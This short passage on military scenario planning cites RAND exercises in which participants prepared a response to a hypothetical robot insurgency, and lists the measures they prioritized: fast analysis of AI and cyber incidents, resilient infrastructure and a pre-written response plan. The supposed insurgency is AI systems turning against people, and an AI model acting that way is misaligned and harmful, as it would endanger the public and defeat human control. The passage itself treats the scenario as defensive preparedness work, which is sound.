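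Military planners also rehearse single scenarios in depth. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A government could want all of these even if it thought a robot insurgency would never happen, because none of them is specific to robots.
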